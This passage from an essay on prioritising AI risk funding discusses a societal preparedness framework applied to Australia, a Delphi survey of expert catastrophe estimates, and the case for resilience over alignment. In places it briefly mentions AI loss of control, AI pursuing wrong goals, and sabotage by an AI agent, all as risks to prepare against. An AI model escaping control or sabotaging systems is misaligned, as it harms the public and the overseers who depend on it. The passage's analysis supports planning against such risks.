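Instead of asking how much money a field already has, a funder can look for the places where society is least prepared. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to do this for a whole country. They sort measurable signs of preparedness, called indicators, into three groups:

- vulnerability, which covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services;
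- coping capacity, which covers what a country can use during and just after a shock, such as emergency services, stocks of medicine and security staff;
- adaptive capacity, which covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or checking orders for synthetic DNA.

Reliance on digital services would count as exposure in the risk equation, but this matters little when the aim is to find gaps.

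Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Some of the results conflict. An international index puts Australia in its top group for cybersecurity, yet only 15 per cent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Another index ranks its health system fifth in the world, but it has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An official who saw only the rankings might have missed these weaknesses.

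The specific findings are more useful than the rankings because governments can act on them. For example, Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but its government could require this. Gandhi and colleagues could not say whether Australia was well enough prepared overall, because they had no standard to compare it with and no matching data for other countries.

Some of their indicators are also weak substitutes for what they are meant to measure. They use the number of developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as a proxy for the number of security professionals, although most developers are not security specialists. No indicator measures how many organisations depend on the same supplier. This gap is surprising because Gandhi and colleagues describe the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police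 in July 2024 and caused losses of more than a billion Australian dollars.

The framework for measuring a society's preparedness leaves out loss of control over AI because researchers had not yet defined that risk well enough to measure preparedness for it. A country could therefore do well on every indicator and still be unprepared for loss of control, the hardest case. A funder who relied on the framework might also favour risks that are easy to measure.

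The Delphi study covers more kinds of risk but relies on expert opinion. The experts rated the information industry, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They agreed much more at the top of the scale than in the middle, both for sectors and for groups of people and organisations, such as users and developers. When a group's typical rating was "extremely vulnerable", they reached a consensus 81 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for "moderately vulnerable". The results are therefore better for identifying the most exposed groups than for ranking moderately exposed ones.

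Saeri and colleagues also asked how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as they were and then if they took practical, cost-effective measures. The table gives the average answers for five of the risks.

| Risk | Carrying on as before | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5 per cent | 12 per cent |
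| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Concentration of power | 18 per cent | 11 per cent |
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | About 17 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Competition between developers | 16.6 per cent | 7 per cent |

The experts expected practical measures to reduce the danger from competition by more than half, a larger share than for the other four. If they are right, competition may be one of the better places for extra effort, although neither of the systemic research directions from 2021 is aimed at it.

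There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined a new safety agency and another a few voluntary promises. Their definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, from which a society can recover. On the 2021 importance scale, by contrast, the top scores are for preventing permanent catastrophes. A measure that prevents many expensive disasters could therefore do very well in the Delphi study but only moderately well on that scale.

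### The most neglected defence

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had already argued for limiting AI's power instead of relying on alignment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further and call for a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one part. They describe resilience as "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they think society needs protection that does not depend on aligning every model or stopping models from spreading.

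The essay announces a research organisation that will study resilience, among other subjects, so its founders have an interest in calling the subject neglected. The claim is still plausible for AI-specific spending. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) similarly warn in *Load-Bearing* that critical infrastructure in the United States is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. But societies spend large sums on hospitals, emergency services and backup power for other reasons, and much of this would help in a disaster involving AI. Whether resilience is the most neglected defence depends on whether that spending is counted as part of it.

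Neglect is also just one of the three scales. Resilience could be important and neglected but still a poor use of money if nobody knew how to improve it. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harm from AI. They describe plans for responding to cyberattacks as fairly mature and software that detects AI-generated content as being at an early stage.

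Fixing one weak point may also achieve little if another remains. Bengio and colleagues recall that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with perfect backups could still be unable to treat patients if its pharmacy's supplier was offline.

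The lack of evidence is a good reason to fund trials before committing very large sums. A health service could have some of its hospitals practise working without their AI systems for a day, then compare how they and its other hospitals cope with the next real breakdown. This would cost little compared with the sums in the funding table, and it would measure tractability, which is currently a guess.

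Funders can start with measures that help against many kinds of harm. For example, a hospital that keeps an offline backup can restore its records after an attack by criminals, a faulty update or sabotage by an AI agent. The backup's value does not depend on who is right about superintelligence, whereas the value of alignment research depends heavily on how likely people are to build an AI that nobody could withstand. Someone who thinks this is likely should still put most of their effort into alignment, but even they have reason to pay for the backup if it is cheap.
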